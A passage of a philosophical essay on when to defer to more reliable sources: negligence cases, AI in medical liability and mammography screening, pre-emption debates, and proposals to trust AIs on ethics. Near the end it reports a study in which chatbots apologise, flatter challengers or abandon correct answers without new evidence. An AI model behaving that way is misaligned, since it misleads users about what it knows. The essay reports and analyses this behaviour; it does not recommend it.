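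The tugs' owner pointed out that most companies did not supply radios. Hand replied that courts, not industries, decide what reasonable care requires, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug pulling half a mile of heavy barges had no other way to learn of the danger. The court held the tugs liable. Hand noted that the case did not depend on this rule, because there was no settled custom about radios to overrule.

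The captains needed to hear the forecast and then act as careful captains would, but nobody suggested that they had to obey it. The court relied on evidence that careful captains who heard it would have taken shelter. The people entitled to complain were those whose barges and coal sank. If a man had gone out alone in his own boat without a radio and lost it, the loss would have been his own fault, and nobody else would have had a claim against him.

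Courts usually protect doctors more than tug owners, because they judge doctors largely by what other doctors do. But in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held eye doctors negligent for not giving a younger patient a simple pressure test for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people under forty. English judges can also reject a common medical practice that has no logical basis, but they rarely do.

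This protection shapes the legal advice about AI. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen argued that a doctor who follows the usual standard of care is generally safe from liability, even if she rejects AI advice that would have been better for the patient. Doctors therefore have an incentive to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argued that the standard will change, and that malpractice law will require doctors to use machine diagnosis once it is demonstrably superior. They worried that this could push human doctors out of diagnosis and eventually make diagnosis less safe, so they wanted the law to keep doctors meaningfully involved.

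Experiments with mock jurors suggest that AI advice already affects how people judge doctors. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI system had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more leniently if he had accepted its advice than if he had rejected it. When it had recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice did not similarly protect him. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found that people were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI system had detected it. Mock jurors don't make law, but a radiologist who reads these results may start to treat the system's flags as orders, even when she has good reason to disagree.

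Before a tool can create a duty, someone has to show that it protects patients better. The clearest recent evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, an AI system sorted the mammograms by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

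| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. The rate was 12% lower with AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance, though some news reports presented it as a proven reduction. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than screening without AI, and the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18, just inside the limit of 1.20 they had set. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant. An earlier analysis that Kohli (2026) cites in *AI-Supported Mammography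 detected more cancers during screening* also found that the system reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

These results give screening programmes a strong reason to consider the system. They may eventually create a duty to adopt it, since a programme that keeps an inferior method without good reason will miss cancers it could have found. Some doubts remain, because the main outcome was interval cancers, not deaths, and screening can find tumours that would never have caused harm. The trial tested radiologists working with the software, so it doesn't show that a radiologist should defer to the software whenever they disagree. Women remain free to refuse a mammogram.

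### How far these duties go

In all these cases, the duty comes from the claim of someone who would otherwise be harmed, such as the flatmate, the child or the woman at the screening clinic. It matters whether the remedy works because an ineffective one would not protect them. If a better vaccine or scanner came along, people might have to use it instead, but they would owe nothing to its inventor or to the source that correctly recommended it.

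A duty of this kind can require only what the danger justifies. Giubilini and Savulescu argue in *Demandingness and public health ethics* that states should try to require only what people already have a moral obligation to do. Vaccination usually meets this standard because the burden is so small. Quarantine may not, since a person can lose weeks of work through no fault of her own. Giubilini and Savulescu think the state should compensate people when it requires more of them than morality does.

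A less intrusive way of protecting the person at risk may also be enough. The man with tuberculosis can protect his flatmate by staying somewhere else until he is no longer infectious. Similarly, under English law a magistrate can order an infectious patient to stay in hospital, which is a severe restriction, but cannot order him to take the drugs that would cure him.

Anyone who imposes a duty on other people also needs evidence that those people can inspect. Common belief is a poor substitute, although the New York court that Harlan quoted accepted it. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court relied on *Jacobson* when it allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom the state had labelled feeble-minded. Many educated people then believed that such operations protected the public from inherited defects. They were wrong about the science and about Buck, whose lawyer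 had barely challenged the state's evidence.

The man with tuberculosis can ask to see the laboratory test that showed he was infectious, and another laboratory can repeat it. Suppose a program with an excellent record classified him as infectious for reasons that nobody could check. It might well be right, and his flatmate would be sensible to sleep elsewhere for a few nights. But if a magistrate confined him to hospital on that basis and he said the program had confused him with another patient, she could not show him that he was mistaken.

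## How much weight to give a source more reliable than oneself

A legislature can give drivers a new duty just by setting a speed limit, but an expert can't make a claim true by asserting it. Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, points out that an expert can only pass on good reasons for a belief, and that if she has none, her word is a misleading reason to hold it.

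Keren nevertheless thinks that experts can give other people a duty to believe them. Such a duty would be easy to understand in the case of someone with no views on the subject, but people often have evidence of their own and must decide what to do with it when a more reliable source gives its answer.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that if an authority believes something, that gives me a reason to believe it too, and this reason replaces my other reasons on the matter. Her pre-emption thesis takes Raz's idea about directives and applies it to belief. The rival total-evidence view is that I should weigh the authority's word together with everything else I know.

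Lackey explains in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) that people can replace their reasons without forgetting them. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it still knows that she is in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive, but she doesn't weigh these facts when deciding whether to stop. On Zagzebski's view, a patient should treat what she has read about her symptoms the same way once a doctor has diagnosed her.

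### The track-record argument

The main argument for pre-emption in belief is the one Raz made about directives: someone who sometimes overrules a better judge loses accuracy, as the driver did with her navigation app. Suppose a program and a trainee radiologist each say whether chest scans show a tumour. Half of the scans do. The program is right 95% of the time and the trainee 70%, on both kinds of scan, and their mistakes are independent. For every 100 scans, the expected results are:

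| | Trainee right | Trainee wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program right | 66.5 | 28.5 |
| Program wrong | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The trainee and the program disagree on 32 scans, and the program is right on 28.5 of those, or about 89%. The trainee gets 95 scans right if she always adopts the program's answer, but only 90 if she keeps her own answer in a random fifth of their disagreements.

Zagzebski also cites experiments in which people and rats predict whether a red or a green light will flash. When the green light flashes 75% of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green on about 75% of trials, as if to match the pattern, so they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

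These examples show that it is a mistake to let the less likely answer win now and then. Someone who weighed both opinions correctly would avoid this mistake by siding with the program on all 32 disagreements. She would get 95 scans right, the same as if she had ignored her own opinion, and only her confidence would differ. She would be 97.8% confident (66.5 out of 68) when she and the program agreed, and 89% confident in the program's answer when they disagreed. If she had ignored her own opinion, she would be 95% confident every time.

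This difference can affect what a person should do. Jill, the doctor choosing between three drugs, needed to be about 96.7% confident that drug B was the cure before prescribing it instead of the safe drug. Suppose her adviser is right 95% of the time and Jill, working independently, identifies the cure 70% of the time. She will never be confident enough to prescribe B if she relies on the adviser alone, but if she also counts her own opinion, she will be confident enough whenever they both pick B.

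However, few people can weigh opinions this accurately. Lackey, who rejects pre-emption, gives an example that favours it. A person knows that he is bad at recognising sexism and that his colleague is good at it. If he weighs her verdict on a remark against his own impressions, both the impressions and his way of weighing them may be sexist. He would probably do better to take her word for it. Pre-emption may therefore be a good policy for people who can't trust themselves to weigh their own opinions correctly, even if perfect weighing would be better.

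The track-record argument also assumes that the less reliable person has no relevant information that the source lacks. Raz stated this assumption when he first made the argument about practical decisions. Suppose the trainee knows that a patient had lung surgery last year and that a suspicious shadow is exactly where the scar should be. The program has seen only the scan. If the trainee is right 99% of the time in cases like this and the program 60%, they will disagree on about 40 scans in 100, and she will be right in about 98.5% of those disagreements.

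These figures are compatible with the program's overall record of 95% if such patients are rare. A source can be much more reliable than a person across a whole field but much less reliable on the question in front of her.

### What a person gives up by replacing her reasons

Suppose a student has worked through a proof of Pythagoras's theorem, and her teacher tells her the theorem is true. Under Zagzebski's thesis, the student should now believe the theorem because her teacher does, and no longer because of the proof. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Christoph Jäger uses such cases of agreement to criticise pre-emption. He calls Zagzebski's approach "Hobbesian" and proposes a "Socratic" one, in which authorities also help people see how their own considerations bear on the question. For example, a teacher who shows a student which step of her proof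 fails gives her more than a correct answer. Jäger's objection, like Kant's complaint about the diet sheet, applies even if the authority is always right.

Katherine Dormandy objects that pre-emption also makes beliefs less secure. A hiker might use a field guide to identify a flower as a Bavarian gentian, and then hear the same from a botanist. If she then relies only on the botanist and he turns out to be a fraud, she will have no grounds for her belief. Dormandy thinks people should keep any reasons that support the authority's opinion. Contrary reasons need no special rule, because a real authority has presumably considered them already, so they no longer count for much.

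Constantin and Grundmann defend a limited version of pre-emption in *Epistemic Authority*. They argue that an authority has usually evaluated the layperson's own evidence better than the layperson has. Learning what the authority believes therefore gives the layperson an "undercutting defeater", which is a reason to stop relying on a piece of evidence. If a wall looks red and I learn that a red lamp is shining on it, I should no longer rely on how it looks, although the wall may still be red. Similarly, if the botanist has examined the same petals as the hiker and knows much better what they show, the hiker shouldn't treat her own reading of the petals as a second reason, because that would count the same evidence twice.

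The strength of this reply depends on how independent the two judgements are. If the hiker would call any purple flower a gentian, her agreement with the botanist adds no evidence. But the trainee and the program look at the same scan and make independent mistakes, so when they agree, they are more likely to be right than the program is on average. The trainee would not be counting the evidence twice, because each of them might catch an error the other made.

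Constantin and Grundmann's version is also easier to reconcile with Jäger's point about understanding. It stops a layperson from relying directly on her own evidence to settle the question, but she can still study that evidence for other purposes, so the student could use the proof to understand why the theorem holds. Still, it would be strange if she understood the proof perfectly and it played no part in why she believed the theorem.

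### Authorities who should not be trusted

Lackey's objections concern people who have chosen the wrong authority. On Zagzebski's account, someone may be justified in believing an authority if she conscientiously judges that the resulting belief will survive her own careful reflection better than one she worked out herself. Lackey points out that a woman raised among white supremacists could easily make this judgement about their teachings, because she would be reflecting with beliefs she had learned from them. The teachings would survive her reflection even better if the group were more isolated.

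This is a serious problem for Zagzebski's standard, but the total-evidence view solves only part of it. Nearly all of the woman's evidence also comes from the group, so weighing it may lead her to the same beliefs. The total-evidence view does let her use evidence that conflicts with the group's teaching. If a black neighbour has been kind to her for years, she can count this against what she has learned, whereas under pre-emption she would have to set it aside.

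Lackey also imagines a churchgoer who regards his pastor as an authority on morality. The pastor tells him that women are morally inferior to men. The churchgoer has known many women and has overwhelming evidence that this is false. If the pastor's word replaces all that evidence, it becomes rational for him to believe the pastor. Lackey thinks we should instead treat experts as advisers, whose word is evidence. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), she concludes that people should never believe anything pre-emptively.

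Grundmann (2021), in *Preemptive Authority*, accepts that pre-emption doesn't allow a layperson to reject an expert's claim merely because it seems outrageous. He thinks this is right, since some outrageous claims are true. Physicists say that a moving clock runs slow, for instance, which most people would have rejected based on their own experience. But he argues that laypeople can still reject some outrageous claims under pre-emption. If a pastor makes an outrageous claim about women, for example, a churchgoer could find out whether other people who plausibly have moral insight agree with it. This would be evidence about the pastor's reliability, and the churchgoer could use it without relying on his own views about women.

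That may be too slow to protect someone from an expert who is abusing her. Lackey later raised the Problem of the Predatory Expert against both the original and modified versions of pre-emption (*Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*). Consider a doctor who molests a patient and tells her it is part of the treatment. Her feeling that no treatment could require this is a reason about a medical matter, so pre-emption seems to require her to ignore it until she has other evidence against him. The total-evidence view lets her act on it immediately. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a narrower pre-emption thesis that allows people to disagree with authorities in a limited range of cases. Any such range has to include this patient's case, and it is hard to see how it could without letting her rely on her own judgement of what the doctor is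 doing.

### Having no opinion

Raz illustrated the track-record argument with a decision about whether to sell some shares. Someone who can't decide keeps the shares, so failing to decide has the same result as deciding not to sell. Keren points out that belief is different, because a person can suspend judgement. If two people disagree about whether a theorem is true, a third can remain undecided.

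If the trainee adopts the program's answer when it matches her own and suspends judgement when it doesn't, she will be wrong about 1.5 scans in 100, compared with the program's 5. Zagzebski's argument therefore doesn't show that always adopting the source's answer is the best way both to gain true beliefs and to avoid false ones.

Keren is right about this, but by suspending judgement the trainee would give up 28.5 true beliefs to avoid 3.5 false ones. That would be worthwhile only if she thought a false belief was more than eight times as bad as a true one was good. She might think so if she were deciding what to print in a textbook. She could not suspend judgement for long in a clinic, where each patient needs to know whether to have further tests.

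Keren also objects to the idea that a source deserves belief whenever it is better than the alternatives. In one example, Al knows nothing about a subject, and Sue, a second-year student, knows slightly more but is still usually wrong. Al would make fewer mistakes by believing Sue than by guessing, but this doesn't justify him in believing her. If someone asked him how he knew, saying that his other methods were even worse would not answer the question. Action is different, because someone who has to act may be justified in choosing the best of several bad options. Zagzebski concedes that her standard must be qualified somewhat for cases like this. Keren thinks that Al also needs grounds for believing that Sue has good reasons for her opinion.

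Despite these objections, Keren supports pre-emption, because he thinks it is part of trusting someone. Parents who trust a babysitter don't put cameras around the house as a precaution. If someone says "Trust me" and we believe him without checking, he can't then criticise us for not checking. Jäger argues in *The Trust Argument for Preemptionism* that trust doesn't support pre-emption. The babysitter example seems to support him, because not looking for further evidence is much easier to defend than disregarding evidence one already has. Parents who trust a babysitter may have good reason not to look for evidence against her, but they shouldn't ignore a bruise on their child's arm.

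### Systems that may have no beliefs

Zagzebski's thesis is about what an authority believes, and it is doubtful whether current AI systems believe anything. This does not worry Zagzebski, who counts even thermometers and GPS devices as authorities, according to Baril's *Epistemic Authority*, a review of her book. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, thinks she applies the word too widely even to people. If I follow a crowd because they seem to know where a lecture is, I rely on their beliefs, but they have not told me anything and I am not accepting their authority.

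Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, reports that the philosopher Rico Hauswald defines an epistemic authority as something that indicates the truth strongly enough for people to adopt the belief it supports. This definition would include AI systems, but Bell objects that it would also make a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age. He would keep the ordinary definition and treat AI systems *as if* they were people giving testimony, wherever the differences between AI systems and people don't affect the question. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) goes further and denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise. It opposes the view that people have an epistemic obligation to rely on a highly accurate system's predictions.

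The word "authority" matters less than these disputes suggest. Tree rings are an excellent reason to believe that a tree is eighty years old, whatever we call them. But Constantin and Grundmann's argument assumes that the authority has evaluated the layperson's own evidence, which a botanist can do and a tree cannot. The program that read the chest scan was never given the patient's surgical history, so it could not have taken that history into account. Their argument therefore supports replacing one's own reasons with a system's answer only if the system had access to those reasons.

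Lange calls the view that an AI system's answers should replace the user's own reasons "AI preemptionism", and argues that the usual objections to pre-emption are stronger when the authority is a machine. A system with an impressive record may seem to have considered everything. It doesn't hesitate or show doubt, so users have fewer signs that something is wrong than they would with a person. Systems can also shape what people see and read, which makes it harder for them to notice that they have come to trust a bad source. And a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained answer has no reasoning left to examine.

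Some of this depends on the system. Many now explain their answers, though the explanation may not accurately describe how the system reached them. Human experts can also be confident and wrong. Lange's point about missing information seems stronger, because a colleague who sees a suspicious shadow may ask whether the patient has had surgery, while a program that only reads scans cannot.

### Deferring by default

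Lange prefers a total-evidence view on which a system's answer is a weighty reason but not a replacement for the user's own. Users should withhold deference, or reconsider it, in four circumstances:

- Domain mismatch: the question is outside the system's validated field.
- Reliability undermining: there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- Conflicting authority: a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
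- Novel evidence: the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, the user defers.

In most cases this rule gives the same answers as pre-emption. If none of the four conditions applies and the trainee simply reads a scan differently from the program, she must adopt its answer. The first three conditions don't clearly distinguish the two views either. A defender of pre-emption can say that a program is not an authority outside its field or when it shows signs of bias, and that two conflicting authorities can't both replace a person's reasons.

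The fourth condition departs from Zagzebski, since it would let the trainee use what she knows about the patient's surgery. It is much closer to Constantin and Grundmann, whose argument doesn't apply when the authority has not considered the layperson's evidence. The condition must be applied carefully, because someone who dislikes an answer can nearly always think of some fact the system didn't have. Lange suggests that a user could give the system the new information and ask again. If the program can take the surgery into account and still reports a tumour, the trainee has much less reason to disagree.

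Lange's rule differs more from pre-emption in what it requires people to do before they defer. The trainee can't notice that the shadow matches a surgical scar unless she looks at the scan and reads the patient's notes. Someone who intends to adopt the program's answer regardless has no reason to do either. Lange expects this continuing involvement to preserve experts' skills. But if one of the conditions applies only once in several hundred scans, a busy trainee may stop looking for it and still believe she is following his rule.

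The rule also leaves open how confident a user should be after deferring. On a total-evidence view, the trainee should be less sure of the program's answer if she reached a different one herself. Her lower confidence could be a good reason to order another test, even though she accepts the program is probably right. A hospital that recorded only whether she followed the program would not see this difference in confidence.

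### If the source could not be wrong

If the trainee knew that the program was infallible about tumours, she could have no good reason to disagree with any answer she knew it had given. Strong enough evidence can outweigh the 19 to 1 odds that a 95% record gives an answer, but no evidence can outweigh certainty. Even the surgical scar wouldn't be a reason to disagree, because the program would be right whether or not anyone had told it about the surgery.

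On both views, one should then hold the same beliefs with the same confidence, and suspending judgement would not prevent any errors. But the trainee could still doubt whether the answer on the screen came from the program, or whether it was about this patient.

Being almost certain that a source is infallible is very different from knowing it. Suppose the churchgoer is 99% sure that his pastor can't be wrong about morality, and thinks that if the pastor can be wrong, his word is no better than a coin toss. Before the sermon, he thought there was one chance in 10,000 that women were morally inferior to men. Hearing the pastor say they are should raise this to only about 2%. It should also reduce his confidence that the pastor is infallible from 99% to about 2%, because he is far more likely to have been wrong about the pastor than about women.

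## How one could tell that a source is superior

The churchgoer thinks his pastor is infallible because of a judgement he made himself, and that judgement could be wrong. Protestants and Catholics argued about a similar problem for centuries. Catholics held that the Church was an infallible guide, so Christians need not depend on their own reading of the Bible. In *The Religion of Protestants* (1638), the English theologian William Chillingworth argued that a believer would need an infallible means of knowing that the Church was infallible, then another to know that the first was infallible, and so on without end.

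The Irish Anglican George Salmon argued in *The Infallibility of the Church* (1888) that someone who becomes a Catholic to escape his own private judgement has to use that judgement to choose the Church. Salmon concluded that such a convert can't be more certain of the Church's teachings than he is that he chose correctly.

John Henry Newman, a convert from the Church of England to Catholicism and later a cardinal, answered Chillingworth in *Certitude*, a chapter of his *Grammar of Assent* (1870). He thought Chillingworth had confused certainty with infallibility. Certainty is about one proposition, while infallibility is a capacity to be right about every question in a subject. Newman was certain that two and two make four, although he often made mistakes in long sums. Likewise, he argued, a fallible person could be certain that the Church was infallible. He also thought Chillingworth's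 demand would rule out too much. If every proof needed another proof behind it, only what is self-evident would be certain, and people would have to give up optics and chemistry as well as the Church.

Newman admitted that people often feel certain and turn out to be wrong. He imagined walking in the moonlight and being sure that a man was standing among the trees, then reaching out and finding only a shadow. His mistake was no reason to doubt what he then found.

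This is a good answer to Chillingworth, but it is weaker against Salmon. It shows that a fallible person could be certain that the Church is infallible, but not that anyone has good enough evidence for that certainty. The man in the moonlight could check what he saw by putting out his arm, and there is no equally simple test for a church. Newman knew this objection well. In an 1860 memorandum, which a biography quotes in *Chapter 28. 'The Grammar of Assent' (1870)*, he put the sceptic's case himself, saying that "It is but an opinion that the Church is infallible" and yet Catholicism makes it a sin to doubt that opinion.

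Salmon's limit is slightly too strict. A fallible church can still teach something true, so a believer could reasonably be surer of one doctrine than of the Church's infallibility, especially if he has other grounds for it. But if he has none, any doubt about whether he chose the right guide is also a reason to doubt what it tells him.

### How a perfect source can give wrong results

Suppose there is a perfect medical adviser online, along with several convincing imitations. A man with a bad back wants to know how much ibuprofen he can take. He has a 90% chance of picking the real adviser. If he does, he has a 95% chance of putting the question properly, which includes mentioning his kidney disease. If he does that too, he has a 95% chance of reading the answer properly, and not taking "three a day" to mean three at once. The chance that all three steps go right is

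0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81.

The adviser never makes a mistake, but something goes wrong in almost one consultation in five. A failed consultation can still give the right answer by luck. If the question were yes-or-no and failed consultations gave the right answer half the time, the person asking would be right about 91% of the time. Luck helps much less with a question about doses, which has many possible answers. A pharmacist who gets 85% of such questions right unaided could do worse by consulting the adviser.

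If the real adviser were right only 99% of the time, the 81% figure would fall by less than one percentage point. But if the man could cut his chance of picking an imitation from 10% to 1%, the figure would rise to about 89%. Once a source is very good, people may gain more from getting better at recognising it than from improving it further.

Testing can't establish that a source is perfect. Newman remarked that no number of successes would prove a claim to infallibility, though a single failure would disprove it. If a source answers 300 test questions without a mistake, it may still err occasionally. The result is good evidence that it errs less than 1% of the time, because a source with a 1% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of doing so well.

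### Choosing between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, when he knows too little to settle the question himself. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes five kinds of evidence that might help:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- whether other experts agree with them
- what people who can judge expertise think of them, including those who award qualifications
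- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. A novice can't check an astronomer's calculations, but he can see whether an eclipse happens on the day she predicted. In this respect AI systems are easier to assess than people, since researchers can give the same program thousands of questions with known answers. But the results apply to the version tested, which its developer may soon replace, and to questions like those in the test, which may not cover what a user asks.

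A user can also consult other people's assessments. A chatbot has no medical degree, but researchers can run trials of medical software, as they did with the Swedish breast-screening system. The user then has to decide which testers to trust, which is Goldman's problem again. Still, judging a few testing bodies may be easier than judging hundreds of programs.

Goldman pointed out that if a guru's followers believe whatever he says, their agreement is no further evidence that he is right. Similarly, agreement between two AI models is extra evidence only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Developers train many models on much of the same text, so someone who consults three chatbots may not be getting three independent opinions.

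Evidence about bias is patchy. A program doesn't earn fees, but the company that sells it may profit from answers that please users. Users can easily find out who owns a chatbot, but seldom how its training affected its answers on a particular subject.

A source's arguments may be the least useful evidence that it is superior, although a chatbot can produce as many as anyone wants. Goldman suggested that a novice who couldn't follow a debate might still notice which expert answered objections more quickly and smoothly. This is weak evidence even about people, since some are just good at debating. It is weaker still for a language model, which can answer an objection fluently whether its claim was right or wrong.

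Where there is no track record, one can try to examine how an expert reaches her conclusions. *Evaluating expertise* calls this a "clear box" approach, as opposed to a "black box" approach that looks only at past accuracy, and notes that examining the expert's reasoning can help to show how far her expertise extends. For an AI system, this could mean studying its internal workings. Few users could do that themselves, so most would have to rely on researchers who can.

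### Authority that nobody can recognise

Raz held that a body has authority over people only if they would do better by following it, doing better matters more in the case at hand than deciding for themselves, and they can know that both of these are true. Without reliable grounds for believing this, he thought, their belief in its authority would be "haphazard". On this view, an infallible adviser would have no authority over anyone if nobody could distinguish it from its imitations.

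Raz requires only that people *can* know these things, so nobody escapes an authority by refusing to look at the evidence for it. Placani (2021) explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that Raz expects people to make reasonable inquiries, and to inquire further when the authority could improve their decisions more.

Placani doubts that people can always know what Raz's condition requires. Her main example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. She argues that if a member would do better by treating the board's rules as binding, this gives the member a reason to act *as if* the board had authority, but not to believe that it does. People can accept something for practical purposes without believing it, and they can believe that a tall ladder is safe but refuse to rely on it until they have checked.

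This objection seems weak as a criticism of Raz, because he thinks a body normally gets its authority by meeting his conditions. If the member knew that the board met them, she would usually have little left to find out about its authority. The objection has more force for someone who agrees with Darwall that the benefits of obedience can't make anyone an authority.

Placani also argues that people may be unable to compare the value of a better decision with the value of making it themselves. Raz conceded that this can happen, and that it is then undetermined whether they are subject to the authority. This will trouble few yacht owners when the rule is about inflatable slides. But someone who asks a superior source whether to marry might find this comparison the hardest part of the problem, and the source's track record wouldn't help her make it.

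Her last criticism is that a member can't tell whether the board brings her closer to "right reason" unless she has some idea of what that requires. Raz never fully explains what it requires, and members with different values would judge the board by different standards. Pre-emption makes checking even harder, because the member is supposed to set aside the reasons she would use to decide whether a rule was good.

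The difficulty about pre-emption has a partial answer. The member can obey the ban all summer and then, in the autumn, compare the number of accidents with last year's. She can keep a record of the ban's effects without acting on her own opinion of it. But this only works if there is something to count. If the board banned fishing from the jetty because it was cruel to fish, she couldn't use the accident figures to judge whether the board was right.

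### Subjects in which people can check the answers

People can often check a diagnosis or a forecast later. A laboratory can examine tissue from a suspected tumour, and anyone can see whether it rained. But some checks require a long wait or many cases. Doctors don't normally take tissue from a woman whose mammogram looks clear, so the researchers in the Swedish trial had to wait up to two years for missed cancers to appear. One dry day doesn't refute a forecaster who gave a 70% chance of rain, but if it rains on only 40 of the next 100 days for which she gives that chance, her forecasts are inaccurate.

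No later event will settle a contested moral question, such as whether it is good to create additional happy people. People can still test a moral adviser on cases where they are already sure of the answer, and reject one that recommends torturing people for fun. But two advisers could both pass this test and still disagree about creating happy people, so the test doesn't help with the questions on which people most need advice.

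In a 2026 essay, Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, discusses whether success on checkable questions could justify trusting AI on the others, which matters to his proposal for handing most major decisions to AI. He thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The plan he finds most promising comes from the researcher Carl Shulman:

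1. Developers train several superintelligent AIs that reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, for example, and another to simple theories.
2. They find out which does best in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. They put philosophical questions to the best one and trust its answers.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the best way to reason about physics may not be the best way to reason about ethics. Success in science might mostly require simple theories that fit the data, while ethics might also require the right starting intuitions. But he argues that the plan seems to get about as close to the right answers as people can, and that superintelligent AIs would probably lack many of the biases that distort human intuitions, such as a failure to grasp large numbers.

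Suppose there is a 50% chance that the methods an AI uses in forecasting carry over to moral questions. If they do, it will answer 90% of yes-or-no moral questions correctly, and if they don't, it will do no better than a coin toss. We should then expect it to be right about 70% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5). Replacing the 90% with 100% would raise that figure only to 75%. Further success in forecasting would therefore not help much unless it also made us more confident that the methods carry over.

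Success in many different fields might be evidence that a source is superior in others too, since a method that worked in mathematics, medicine and history would be more likely to work elsewhere than one that worked only in chess. But two AIs could score equally well in all these fields and still disagree about ethics, because one relies on intuitions about cases and the other on general principles. Shulman's test would then give no reason to prefer either.

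Commenters on the Forethought essay suggested going beyond test scores. One argued that people should adjust for the differences between checkable and uncheckable subjects, and ask whether the AI's basic ways of reasoning about philosophy are plausible in themselves. This seems right, but it raises the same problem Salmon saw in choosing a church. People choosing an AI would have to use their own philosophical judgement to decide what was plausible, even though they were consulting it because its judgement might be better than theirs.

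Bentham's Bulldog also describes an "escalating ladder", in which philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, the best of those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people being better at recognising good philosophy than at producing it, which another commenter said was "not at all obvious". It is probably true of recognising a bad argument once someone else has pointed it out. But Bentham's Bulldog admits that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and reach different conclusions, in which case their grades would not show which of them was right. He suggests trusting the AIs where several different methods lead to the same answer. As with the three chatbots, agreement would be strong evidence only if the methods were unlikely to share mistakes.

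### What a chatbot's firmness tells its user

A user who can't check an answer may try challenging it, assuming that a source that knows the subject will stand firm. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI models respond to such challenges. The researchers asked 14 models 210 questions about subjects such as health, law and history, then challenged the answers with prepared remarks ranging from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". Another AI model classified the 32,340 replies, and the researchers checked a sample of its classifications against a human expert's.

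The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it in under 2%. But 85% of the replies sounded accommodating, for instance because they apologised or praised the user. A third contained an explicit apology, and most of those still kept the original claim. In one example, a model that had correctly dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1989 told the user he was right, repeated the date and apologised for its error. An apology is therefore poor evidence that the model has changed its answer, let alone that the answer was wrong.

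The study didn't test whether models defend correct answers more firmly than incorrect ones, and it had few incorrect answers to compare. Two other AI models rated about 96% of the initial answers to the factual questions as correct, and a manual check of 50 answers matched their ratings. Across all question types, models dropped or replaced about 17 in 100 claims. If the rate was the same for factual questions, at least 13 of those 17 answers would have been correct, because only about 4 in 100 were wrong. The challenges contained no new evidence, so the models had no good reason to give up the correct answers.

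A model's firmness when challenged is evidence that its answer is right only if it keeps its right answers at a higher rate than its wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 90 questions in 100 right and, when challenged, keeps 81 of its right answers and 4 of its 10 wrong ones. An answer it keeps is then about 95% likely to be right, but an answer it withdraws is still 60% likely to be right (9 out of 15). If it kept 80% of both kinds, an answer it kept would be 90% likely to be right, the same as before the challenge.

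Other evidence suggests that a model's backing down is a poor guide to whether its first answer was wrong. Alnasser and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models reversed about 46% of their answers when a user simply asked whether they were sure, and their accuracy fell by 17% on average.

Firmness also varies between models. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40%, and the differences didn't follow the models' general ability. When a model stands firm, that may reflect how its developer trained it more than whether its answer is right. Replies about advice are also hard to interpret. When users challenged health advice, 57% of the replies referred them to a doctor or another outside source, which may be sensible whether or not the original advice was good.

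Asking for evidence one can look up is more useful. Only 12% of the replies named a source, but one model defended its answer about the length of a US presidential term by citing Article II of the Constitution. The user can check that answer by reading Article II, however confident the model sounded.

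## Taking moral judgements from someone else or from a machine

Most people would take a radiologist's word for a diagnosis, but taking someone's word about right and wrong seems stranger. The best-known example is in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (Howell, 2012). Howell happily uses Google Maps to find restaurants, and he imagines Google releasing a second app that answers moral questions. In his example, a user hesitating over a steak asks the app about animal suffering. The app is always right, and she believes its answer without seeing why it is right.

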